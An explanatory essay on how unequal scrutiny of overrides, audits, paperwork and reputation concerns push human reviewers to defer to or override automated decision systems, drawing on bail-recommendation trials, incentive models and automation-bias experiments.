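# How accountability rules shape human deference to automated decision systems

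## What a reviewer answers for

An automated decision system is software that takes the recorded facts of a case and proposes an action, such as granting a loan, holding a defendant or stopping a payment. In many organisations, a member of staff then accepts or rejects the proposal. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a paper on software that helps people decide, describes this as the conventional model in most research on human decisions with AI. Legislators also favour this model. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats such staff, cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require a person to oversee or take part in an algorithmic decision.

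Many employers let a reviewer accept an automated system's proposal with one click but require an explanation for rejecting it. Reviewers who know they will be questioned only if they reject a proposal may come to prefer accepting.

In a hypothetical case, a woman on a low income receives housing benefit from her city. The agency's software mistakenly matches her to the payroll record of another woman with the same name and year of birth. It treats the other woman's wages as undeclared income and adds a recommendation to stop payment to a caseworker's queue. The caseworker could discover the error by opening the payroll file and comparing the two women's addresses. If he accepts the recommendation, the case closes. If he rejects it, a box opens for written reasons and the file goes to his supervisor. A quality team may also review the file some months later, and it reviews rejections far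 more often than acceptances.

The line in the queue is a recommendation, meaning an action that the system proposes. A score or prediction, such as a 70 per cent chance of undeclared income, leaves the action open until somebody decides how high a chance is high enough. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive both. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of that recommendation.

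The caseworker is the reviewer because he has the authority to accept or reject the recommendation. He overrides it if he rejects it and ratifies it if he accepts it, whether or not he opened the payroll file. A log that records only his click doesn't show whether he opened the file.

### The four results

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow it or not. In an office with the caseworker's rules, these four outcomes have quite different consequences for the reviewer.

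| Result | What happened | Who usually finds out | What happens to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ratification | The claimant did hide wages; he accepts | Nobody looks | Nothing, apart from credit for a closed case |
| Missed error | The wages were someone else's; he accepts | The claimant, when the rent money fails to arrive; the agency, only if she appeals or complains | Usually nothing, since the mistake looks like the system's |
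| Right override | The wages were someone else's; he rejects | The supervisor who reads his reasons; the claimant never learns that she was at risk | Extra work, and one more rejection on his record |
| Wrong override | The claimant did hide wages; he rejects | The supervisor, the quality team or a later fraud check | A correction, with his name and his own written reasons on the file |

The table would change if the system had recommended that payments continue. A missed error would then mean paying someone who wasn't entitled to the money, and the recipient, who is best placed to know about the error, would have a strong reason not to report it.

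Errors can remain common even when a person reviews the cases. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused people of fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of the accusations wrong where the system had worked alone, and 44 per cent wrong where a human reviewer had taken part. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

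Researchers mostly call a missed error "over-reliance" and a wrong override "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure one or both, and describes a finer division that also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. If a caseworker would have confused the two women without any help, the software did not lead him into the mistake. But if he had noticed the second address and dropped the point when he saw "stop payment", he gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Twenty of the 22 experiments made people commit to an answer first, partly to tell these situations apart. An agency whose staff see the recommendation as soon as they open the file has no record of what they thought before seeing it.

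### Mistakes that never come to light

The woman with the common name can at least prove her case. The dispute is about past wages, and a payslip or a letter from the employer shows whose they were. Many recommendations are instead about the future, and a wrong decision can prevent the events that would have shown it was wrong.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. He wanted to know whether software would have decided past applications better than the human loan officers had. If an officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid. But if an officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted, there was no repayment record to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem,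 because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The lender can therefore see which loans lost it money, but not which refusals were mistakes, and the applicants who would have repaid have no way to show it.

Bail works the same way. A person who stays in jail cannot miss a court date, and so cannot demonstrate that he would have kept it. The Dane County trial included 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give divide as follows. (Some people pay cash bail and go home, but how they would have behaved on a signature bond remains unknown.)

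| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Does conduct on a signature bond become visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | Yes |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 162 (17.1%) | Yes |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | No |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 173 (18.2%) | No |

If a judge overrides a recommendation of cash bail and the person commits a crime, the police record shows the mistake and the case file shows that she made it. If she follows the recommendation and the person would have come to court without any trouble, no record shows a mistake. She would face this imbalance even if the court had no rules about overrides. It favours the harsher decision, so it pushes her towards deference only when the system recommends that decision. When the system recommends a signature bond, the mistake nobody can see is overriding it to require cash bail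 unnecessarily.

How much do the hidden cases matter to someone who wants to compare the judge with the formula? Write A for the recommendation and D for the judge's decision, with 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. Cases in which A and D agree drop out, since judge and formula are then right or wrong together. Cases with A = 1 and D = 0 have a visible outcome. That leaves the cases with A = 0 and D = 1. Each is either a mistake by the formula, which would have released someone who went on to offend or miss court (count its cost as 1), or a mistake by the judge, who demanded money from someone who would have behaved well (cost ℓ). The true difference between the two could therefore lie anywhere in a range whose width, as D’Amour derives it, is

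(1 + ℓ) × Pr(D = 1, A = 0).

With both mistakes counted equally and 7.4 per cent of cases in that group, the range is just under 15 percentage points wide.

A randomised trial can answer the narrower question of whether seeing a recommendation changes how often a judge decides wrongly. In Dane County, cases were randomly assigned to reach the judge with or without a recommendation, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers can observe which of these people were released on a signature bond, but can't identify those who had to post cash unnecessarily. Because the two shares add up to the same total in each group, the difference in unnecessary cash bail can be calculated from the difference in successful releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that showing the recommendation did not significantly change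 how often the judge decided wrongly.

The method yields averages, so it cannot show whether the judge was wrong about any particular person. Attempts to fill in the missing outcomes case by case all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same loss of evidence in any setting where earlier decisions screened people in or out, not just bail.

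### The forms that unequal scrutiny takes

Unequal scrutiny means any rule or habit that burdens a reviewer more for overriding the system than for approving its decision. The caseworker encounters several forms of it in one morning.

When a reviewer must give written reasons for overriding the system, writing them takes him ten minutes and leaves a text that someone can later quote against him, whereas accepting the system's output leaves none. Requiring a supervisor's signature adds delay and puts his judgement before the person who writes his appraisal. The supervisor has her own motive to send the override back, because she must put her name to it.

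The effect of an audit depends on how likely each kind of decision is to be checked. Suppose a quality team reviews one in five of the cases where caseworkers override the system and one in a hundred of the cases where they accept its recommendation. If caseworkers make a hundred wrong overrides and miss a hundred system errors in a year, the team will review about twenty of the wrong overrides and one of the missed errors. A manager who reads the team's tally will conclude that overrides cause nearly all the problems, and may well tighten the rules on them.

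Targets can also discourage disagreement without mentioning it. If management expects forty closed cases a day and a rejection takes five times as long as an acceptance, each override makes the target harder to meet. Other targets limit disagreement directly, such as a ceiling on the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles for human oversight that throughput measures should not harm the careers of reviewers who override, and that somebody should review agreements as well as disagreements.

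Personal liability is harder to classify. It falls more heavily on reviewers who override the system where "I followed the system" works as a defence and "I disagreed with the system" does not. But organisations also blame people for following the system. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the legal and moral blame for an incident, sometimes with no real power to have prevented it. A reviewer in that position may also be held responsible for missing an error, at least if the error becomes public.

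In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) uses "accountability asymmetry" for the gap between people, who have careers to lose, and software, which does not. Unequal scrutiny, by contrast, is a gap between two choices open to the same person.

Any of these forms can exist without a written policy. For example, a supervisor who asks about rejections but never about acceptances creates unequal scrutiny by herself.

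### Judging the result or judging the work

An agency can hold the caseworker accountable in two ways. Outcome accountability means judging him on whether the decision turned out right. Process accountability means judging him on how he reached it, such as whether he opened the payroll file, compared the addresses, and drew a conclusion that followed from what he found.

Selective labels make the choice between outcome and process accountability more important than it might seem. An agency can apply outcome accountability only where it can observe an outcome, so a court that evaluated its judges by results would be evaluating them almost entirely on the people they released. Process accountability can cover the remaining cases, because a supervisor can ask what a reviewer looked at without knowing what the outcome would have been, but a reviewer can also open a file just to appear diligent.

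An agency can avoid both difficulties, though only for a sample, by planting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in the queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them. The agency already knows the right answers and need not wait for events, but it learns nothing about the kinds of error it did not think to plant.

### When deference is right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces the idea to work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of this possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

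Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Some definitions are looser, such as the one *Algorithm, expert, or both?* takes from Mahmud and colleagues, which covers any neglect, conscious or not, of algorithmic decisions in favour of one's own or other people's. Under that definition, a caseworker who rightly saved the woman's rent money might count as averse, which is a good reason to keep the condition about better results.

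Both terms describe a person's tendencies, whereas unequal scrutiny is a feature of the job. The caseworker may open the payroll file, see the second address, suspect a mix-up, and accept anyway because a rejection would take him the afternoon. He looked for evidence and found it, so automation bias is the wrong diagnosis, and training him to be more vigilant would not help much. His case looks the same in the agency's log as that of a colleague who never opened the file.

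It is also identical to a ratification that was entirely sensible. Deference is not itself a fault. It is right when the system is right and the reviewer has nothing to add, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk assessment, offer a simple way to think about what "nothing to add" means. The software predicts from recorded facts X. The human predicts from X, from further facts U that the software never receives, and from noise ε, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner:

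machine prediction = f(X), human prediction = g(X, U, ε).

An override based on U can improve the decision. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a medical treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient, a Jehovah's Witness, refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. A reviewer can also read X better than the software does, as the caseworker would by comparing addresses. But an override based on ε mostly replaces a consistent answer with a random one, so a reviewer who has checked and has neither a better reading of X nor a further fact should accept the software's answer.

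The sensible test is whether a reviewer is more willing to follow recommendations when they are better, which is close to the criterion that *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* uses. An override rate does not measure this. The Dane County judge departed from the recommendation in about 24.5 per cent of the cases where it was shown, which could reflect healthy independence or stubbornness. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it about 30 per cent of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and showing the recommendation raised it by about 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk assessments and that there is little evidence on when their overrides make decisions better or worse.

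## Models of the reviewer's incentives

A caseworker who finds the second address and still accepts the recommendation may be doing what his job rewards. Economists model such behaviour by assuming that a person chooses whichever option is likely to have the least bad consequences for her. Their models differ on whether an override may bring the reviewer extra blame if it goes wrong or make her look clever.

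### Blame for a wrong override

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge deciding on bail, holding the defendant is safe and releasing him is risky. The outcome is bad if he would commit a crime or miss court once released, and good otherwise. The judge has information the software lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, while the software uses patterns in past cases that the judge cannot see.

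Holding someone who would have behaved well costs c₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend costs c₂. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, after she has considered everything, including the recommendation. If she releases, she expects a cost of p × c₂. If she holds, she expects (1 − p) × c₁. She should therefore release when

p × c₂ ≤ (1 − p) × c₁, which is the same as p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

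Suppose a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong detention, so that c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20 per cent. The reviewer should release a defendant with a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome and hold one with a 25 per cent chance.

A recommendation should affect this decision only through p. If the software recommends holding, the judge learns that something in the records points to danger and raises her estimate, but the threshold stays at 0.20. McLaughlin and Spiess add a second effect, an extra personal loss for a judge who overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. This loss is Δ₂ when she wrongly releases someone the software would have held, and Δ₁ when she wrongly holds someone it would have released. She suffers no extra loss when an override turns out right, or when she makes a mistake by following the software.

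After a "safe" recommendation, a wrong release now costs her c₂ + Δ₂, so she releases only when

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂).

After a "risky" recommendation, a wrong detention costs her c₁ + Δ₁, so she releases whenever

p ≤ (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁).

The first threshold is lower than the original and the second is higher, so the judge needs stronger evidence to go against the recommendation, whether to release or to hold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra losses grow, she follows the recommendation at least as often and the public is never better off. The software is as accurate as before, but the decision reflects less of what she knows.

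### An audit that checks only overrides

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a court audits half of all overrides and never audits a ratification. An auditor who finds a mistake imposes a penalty of 10, in units where needlessly holding one person costs 1. A judge then expects a penalty of 5 for each wrong override, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 5, and her thresholds become

- after a "safe" recommendation: 1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 0.10
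- after a "risky" recommendation: (1 + 5) / (1 + 4 + 5) = 0.60

If her estimate lies between 10 and 60 per cent, she does whatever the software recommends. For example, if she gives a defendant a 40 per cent chance of a bad outcome, the expected loss to the public is 1.6 from releasing him and 0.6 from holding him, so she should hold him. But if the software has recommended release, holding him also carries a 60 per cent chance that she is wrong against advice, which adds 3 to her expected loss. Her total is then 3.6 for holding him and 1.6 for releasing him, so she releases him.

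The damage depends on how many cases fall in that range. McLaughlin and Spiess use a stylised example where these cases can be counted. The judge's evidence gives a number H, and the software's evidence gives a number M. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever H and M total 1 or more. The software recommends holding if M is above one half, and the judge sees H and the recommendation but not M.

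With the court's numbers in this example, a judge without software has an average loss from mistakes of 0.40 per case. With the recommendation and no audit, the loss is 0.20, and she overrides in 25 per cent of cases. When the court audits overrides, she overrides half as often and the loss rises to 0.31, which cancels about half of the software's benefit. If the penalties are so heavy that she never overrides, the loss approaches 0.63, which is worse than having no software. McLaughlin and Spiess prove the stronger result that, in some settings, every possible way of giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none.

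The threshold of 0.60 assumes that an auditor can recognise a wrong detention. McLaughlin and Spiess doubt that this is usually possible. No one sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and a manager who turns down a good applicant never sees her work. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have trouble with an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. In such jobs Δ₁ is close to zero. The judge's threshold is then 0.10 after a "risky" recommendation and the correct 0.20 after a "safe" one, so the audit makes her defer only to cautious advice. She is more likely to defer to both kinds of advice where the facts emerge whatever she decides, as in a dispute over past wages.

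An organisation can have this problem without auditing anybody. Psychologists find that people judge outcomes against a reference point and tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the reviewer takes the recommendation as her reference point, an override that fails feels like a loss she brought on herself. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same choices as their model, with Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂, where λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the judge's thresholds are 0.11 and 0.33.

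### Other penalties

The table applies the same reasoning to other rules a court might adopt. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from McLaughlin and Spiess, though the last row uses one of their formulas. The final two columns are for the example with H and M, and leave out any penalties or paperwork the judge faces.

| Rule | Threshold after "safe" | Threshold after "risky" | Share of cases overridden | Average cost of mistakes |
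|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 0.20 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.20 |
| Audit half of overrides; penalty 10 for any mistake | 0.10 | 0.60 | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| Audit half of all decisions; penalty 10 for any mistake | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Audit half of all decisions; penalty 2 for a wrong detention, 8 for a wrong release | 0.20 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.20 |
| No audit; each override takes paperwork worth 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.21 |

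Auditing every kind of decision at the same rate, with the same penalty for any mistake, sets the judge's threshold for detention at (1 + 5) / (1 + 5 + 4 + 5) = 0.40 whatever the software recommends. She no longer has a private reason to agree with the software. But she now weighs a wrong detention at 6 and a wrong release at 9, while the public weighs them at 1 and 4, so she releases too many people. Her override rate is 25 per cent, the same as in a court with no penalties, because she rejects more of the advice to detain and less of the advice to release, and the two changes cancel. A manager who tracked only the override rate would miss both changes.

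Penalties proportional to the harm remove this second distortion. If auditors check half the decisions, penalties of 2 for a wrong detention and 8 for a wrong release add an expected 1 and 4 to the reviewer's losses from these errors. Both losses double, so their ratio stays the same and the threshold returns to 0.20.

The same rule applies to a reviewer who cares only about the penalties, for whom c₁ and c₂ are zero. If the court audits only overrides, she always agrees, because that avoids every penalty. If it audits every decision with a flat penalty, she uses a threshold of one half. With proportional penalties, she behaves like a judge who cares about more than the penalties.

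This remedy needs an auditor who can recognise both kinds of mistake. If the court audits all decisions alike but can never tell that a detention was unnecessary, the judge is penalised only for wrong releases, and the threshold for detention falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 4), or about 0.11, whichever recommendation the software makes. The judge then no longer defers to the software but detains too many people. Choosing which files to audit and how to judge them is a separate problem.

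Unlike blame, paperwork burdens the reviewer even when she is right. She releases after a "safe" recommendation when 4p + 0.5 ≤ 1 − p, or p ≤ 0.10, and after a "risky" one when 4p ≤ 1 − p + 0.5, or p ≤ 0.30. In general, with a paperwork burden of d, the thresholds are (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂) and (c₁ + d) / (c₁ + c₂), within the limits of 0 and 1.

In the main model, a reviewer who is certain that the software is wrong always overrides it, because she has no reason to fear blame for a mistake. In the version with paperwork, she never overrides a "safe" recommendation once the paperwork burden d is greater than c₁, even if she knows the recommendation is wrong. The caseworker who saw the second address and accepted the recommendation anyway fits the version with paperwork much better. His agency would gain little by promising not to punish honest errors, and more by making it as quick to reject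 a recommendation as to accept one.

All these results assume that the reviewer would weigh the two mistakes correctly if left alone. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if she would not, pressure to agree with the software may improve her decisions. Suppose a judge gives a needless detention a weight of only 0.25, so she releases only people with at most about a 6 per cent chance of a bad outcome. An expected penalty of 0.75 for needlessly detaining someone against the software's advice would bring that threshold back to 20 per cent whenever the software recommends release. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring overrides closely if the agency has evidence that its reviewers are biased and the recommendation doesn't share their bias.

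### Keeping the recommendation back

McLaughlin and Spiess's remedies change what the reviewer sees and leave the penalties as they are. They first note that good advice differs from a good decision. In the example with H and M, software that decided alone should release only when M is 0.20 or less, but software that advises a judge does best with a cut-off of one half, because the judge will add what she knows. If she fears blame for releasing against advice, the software should recommend holding less often than it would with that cut-off, so that fear distorts her choice in fewer cases. They prove this for small extra losses, under further assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

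Adding a "don't know" output to the software produces a larger improvement. Shashikumar and colleagues built such an output into a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this output helps because three possible outputs convey more information than two, and because a reviewer who receives no recommendation cannot be blamed for going against one.

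The court example shows both effects. The software recommends release when M is in the lowest third, answers "don't know" in the middle third, and recommends holding in the highest third. With this system, the average loss from mistakes falls from 0.20 to 0.13 for a judge who faces no audit and from 0.31 to 0.18 for a judge who is audited only on overrides, a reduction almost twice as large. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that, if the "don't know" answer carries no penalty, some version of the three-answer system always does at least as well as the better of the software alone and the person alone.

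The argument is more complicated when the reviewer normally sees a full risk score. A doctor may read a score of 80 per cent as advice to order a test, even though nobody has recommended one. But hiding scores removes information, and a reviewer who feels no pressure to agree with them can only do worse without it. If she does feel pressure, hiding the scores closest to the cut-off can help. She loses little, because those scores barely indicate which action is better, yet she fears contradicting a score just past the cut-off as much as one far past it. The benefit shrinks as the range of hidden scores widens, because the software begins to hide scores that would have been useful.

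A missing recommendation must also be neutral. If the software tended to make no recommendation for dangerous defendants, judges would learn to treat its absence as advice to detain. The model also implies that when a reviewer already has the score, an explicit recommendation adds only pressure. Dane County gives its judges both. This would be a mistake if the judges shared the county's view of the costs, but the defence described above applies if the county adds the recommendation because it distrusts their view.

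### Overriding to look able

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what reviewers will do. In its model, a worker forecasts a binary outcome after seeing an algorithm's forecast and forming his own impression. The worker knows whether he is high-skilled, but the manager doesn't. A high-skilled worker's impression is more accurate than the algorithm, and a low-skilled worker's is less accurate. The manager sees both forecasts, learns the outcome, and revises her opinion of the worker, who only wants to be thought high-skilled.

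The company would like able workers to follow their own impressions and weak ones to follow the algorithm, but that arrangement would collapse. If only able workers overrode the algorithm, any override would prove ability, even one that turned out wrong, so every weak worker would start overriding too. Weitzner shows that in equilibrium, weak workers override some of the time when their impression differs from the algorithm's, just often enough that they would gain nothing by overriding more or less often.

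In his worked example, half the workers are able and forecast correctly 62 per cent of the time. The other half are weak and are right 55 per cent of the time, while the algorithm is right 60 per cent of the time. Weak workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5 per cent of the cases where they disagree with it. With the algorithm's help, workers' forecasts are right 58.54 per cent of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone and barely better than the 58.5 per cent they would manage without it. If everyone used the algorithm as the company wished, the figure would be 61 per cent.

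Weitzner's equations also give the manager's estimate of the chance that the worker is able. It is about 53.4 per cent after a correct override, against 52.7 after correct agreement, and 46.2 per cent after a wrong override, against 45.3 after wrong agreement. The worker therefore looks slightly better for having disagreed, whether he was right or wrong. The weak worker is restrained because his overrides are more likely to be wrong.

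The three accuracies in this case are nearly equal, but a similar result holds with wider gaps. If the accuracies are 80 per cent for the able worker, 55 for the weak one and 70 for the algorithm, the weak worker still overrides the algorithm in about four out of five disagreements under the same equations. Weitzner proves that a more accurate algorithm reduces these overrides, because a worker who contradicts it is more likely to be wrong, though it never eliminates them.

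Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* made a similar argument earlier about people who receive instructions from other people. Someone may obey an instruction because it contains information he can't ignore. But if only he knows how good his own information is, he may disobey to make others think he is competent.

For a rough comparison with the judge, a gain in reputation can count as the opposite of a paperwork burden. If an override is worth 0.5 to her, her threshold is 0.30 after a "safe" recommendation and 0.10 after a "risky" one, and between those values she contradicts whatever she is told. A paperwork burden of exactly 0.5 would cancel the gain and return her threshold to 0.20. Some friction on overrides may therefore be worthwhile in a profession where independence brings prestige. The right amount is hard to set, because a form that discourages a weak reviewer from showing off takes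 just as long for an able reviewer who has a good reason to override.

Weitzner also considers hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager, who would then have nothing to compare the worker's forecast with. He thinks this is impractical because the staff who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and managers would be tempted to look. A fixed long-term wage would remove the motive but might attract mostly weak workers. Asking the worker for his own impression and letting the manager make the forecast doesn't help, because the weak worker still wants to report a disagreement.

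The model is also limited to decisions that are important and fairly rare, such as a treasurer's forecast of cash flow. If a worker makes many decisions, the company soon learns from the results how good the worker is. A caseworker who closes forty files a day in an office that checks the results therefore has less to gain from appearing independent than a judge or a senior doctor does.

To support his model, Weitzner cites an experiment by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients rated doctors lower if they relied on computerised advice. He also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The experiment bears directly on reputation, but it measured doctors' reputation with patients rather than employers. The finding about judges fits his model, but he acknowledges that it would look much the same if judges were simply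 making mistakes.

### Agreeing to look able

Concern for reputation can also produce conformity. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when an employer does better by not seeing an employee's decisions. A well-known result by Bengt Holmström is that more information cannot hurt the employer if the problem is getting people to work hard and their contracts can depend on whatever she observes. Prat instead considers experts on short contracts, where the problem is whether they use what they know.

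His numerical example has no setting, but it's easier to follow in a fraud office. Half of the files involve fraud, and half of the investigators are able. An able investigator always recognises fraud, but on a clean file his impression is no better than a coin toss. A weak investigator guesses on every file. Unlike Weitzner's worker, neither knows which kind he is.

Suppose the employer learns only whether each call was right. A right call raises her estimate that the investigator is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. The investigator does best by being right as often as possible, so he reports his honest impression and is right 5/8 of the time.

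Now suppose the employer also sees the investigator's call. If he says "clean" and the file turns out to involve fraud, she knows he is weak, because an able investigator would have recognised it. If he says "fraud" and is right, her estimate of the probability that he is able rises to 2/3. If the file proves to be clean, either call leaves her estimate at 1/2. Saying "fraud" is therefore never worse for his reputation than saying "clean" and is sometimes better, so every investigator always says "fraud". They are right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

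The problem arises because ability shows in only one kind of case. If able investigators were also right on at least three quarters of clean files, investigators would report honestly even when the employer could see their decisions, and she would learn more about her staff by seeing them. Prat derives the general condition and shows that concealing the decision helps the employer only when that condition is not met.

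Prat's paper doesn't include an algorithm, and extending it to one requires a guess about what supervisors believe. If they think able reviewers mostly agree with a good system, then agreeing makes a reviewer look able, as saying "fraud" did, and people will agree against their own judgement. If they think able reviewers catch the system's mistakes, reviewers will be under pressure to override it, as in Weitzner's model. The pressure within an office could change direction as the software improved or after a public failure.

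In a further result relevant to courts and lenders, Prat lets the employer see decisions with one probability and outcomes with another. The more likely she is to learn outcomes, the more often she can observe decisions without causing conformity, because the fear of being proved wrong leads people to act on what they believe. This is a problem for courts, where the people who appraise judges see every decision but cannot tell whether a detention was needed. Hiding decisions from them would be hard, because judges announce their decisions in public.

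Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers the case where nobody ever learns the outcome. He shows that when firms rely on subjective appraisal, workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions, and that this incentive comes from the firm's need to make them put in effort. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss wants to know some number. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If no better information will ever arrive, she can reward careful work only by paying him more when his answer is close to hers.

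Paying an employee to match his boss's opinion does harm only because he has some idea of what she thinks. As Prat explains in his account of the model, the employee shades his report towards her opinion. Suppose he works out that a project will cost 60 and has heard that the boss expects about 80. Under this pay scheme he reports something in between, and she loses part of the information she paid him to find. She can get an honest answer by making his pay independent of his report, but then he has no reason to work hard. Prendergast concludes that firms may rationally give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that they will tend to centralise decisions.

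A supervisor who can't check the facts of a case may use the software's answer in the same way, and praise reviewers whose decisions match it. Matching is easier for her reviewers than for Prendergast's employee, because the answer is on their screen and they can match it perfectly without opening the file. She could learn something about their work from their agreement only if they had to record their decisions before seeing the recommendation.

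Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute Prendergast's view that honesty and effort conflict. They argue that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, makes the worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. If they are right, Prendergast's yes-men result from poor contracts. Few agencies write caseworkers' contracts that carefully, so his model may still describe the typical office better.

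### What the models assume

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge understands exactly how reliable the software is and draws the correct conclusion from each recommendation. They mention alternatives but don't solve them. In one, the judge takes every recommendation for the software's best decision, when the designers have adjusted it to allow for her fears. Weitzner and Prat reduce ability to two levels and every choice to a yes or a no. In all of these models the organisation's supervisors have no careers to protect, whereas a real supervisor may prefer a mistake she can attribute to the software.

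The algebra also doesn't determine the size of the extra loss. A penalty of 10 makes the arithmetic easy, but in a real court Δ₂ might be large or close to zero. Albright's study of bail decisions tests whether judges act as though a recommendation changes the penalty they face for a mistake.

Perhaps the most serious omission in the first model is effort. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge receives her private evidence without effort, whereas the caseworker has to open the payroll file. Suppose that, after a "safe" recommendation, a reviewer puts the chance of a bad outcome at 0.30, and that reading the file would move her estimate to 0.15 or 0.45 with equal probability. With the correct threshold of 0.20, the file is worth reading because it would change her decision half the time and lower the expected loss from a mistake from 0.70 to 0.575. If she faces audits only on overrides, her threshold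 is 0.10, and nothing in the file could change her decision. She has no reason to open it, though to an observer her behaviour would look like automation bias. Some of the experiments with bonuses for independent work start from a model that includes this effort.

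## Controlled experiments on reviewers and on blame

The models predict what reviewers will do if they fear blame, dislike paperwork or want to look competent, but they don't show how strong these motives are. Experimenters can measure that by randomly assigning people to groups with different rules and planting errors in the task. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in how many errors the groups catch must come from the rule.

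### The simulated cockpit

In the 1990s psychologists working with NASA began to study accountability and automation together, because computers were taking over much of the work of flying an airliner. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes a task in which 80 students each used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended which button to press. Skitka's team told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map never did.

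The team planted two kinds of failure among 100 events. In six events the aid gave no warning, and students who did nothing made what Skitka calls an omission error. In another six the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, and students who followed it made a commission error, which is a missed error in the sense used here. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events without a warning, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

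Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain this very well, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its recommendations were right 82 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 per cent. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or their performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring decisions, reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found that making people responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias.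 Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), reports that the improvement covered both omission and commission errors.

Participants in these experiments had to answer for how well they did, and they were as accountable for following a wrong recommendation as for ignoring a right one. The result favours holding reviewers to account for every decision. It doesn't support the caseworker's rule, which requires an explanation only for rejecting a recommendation.

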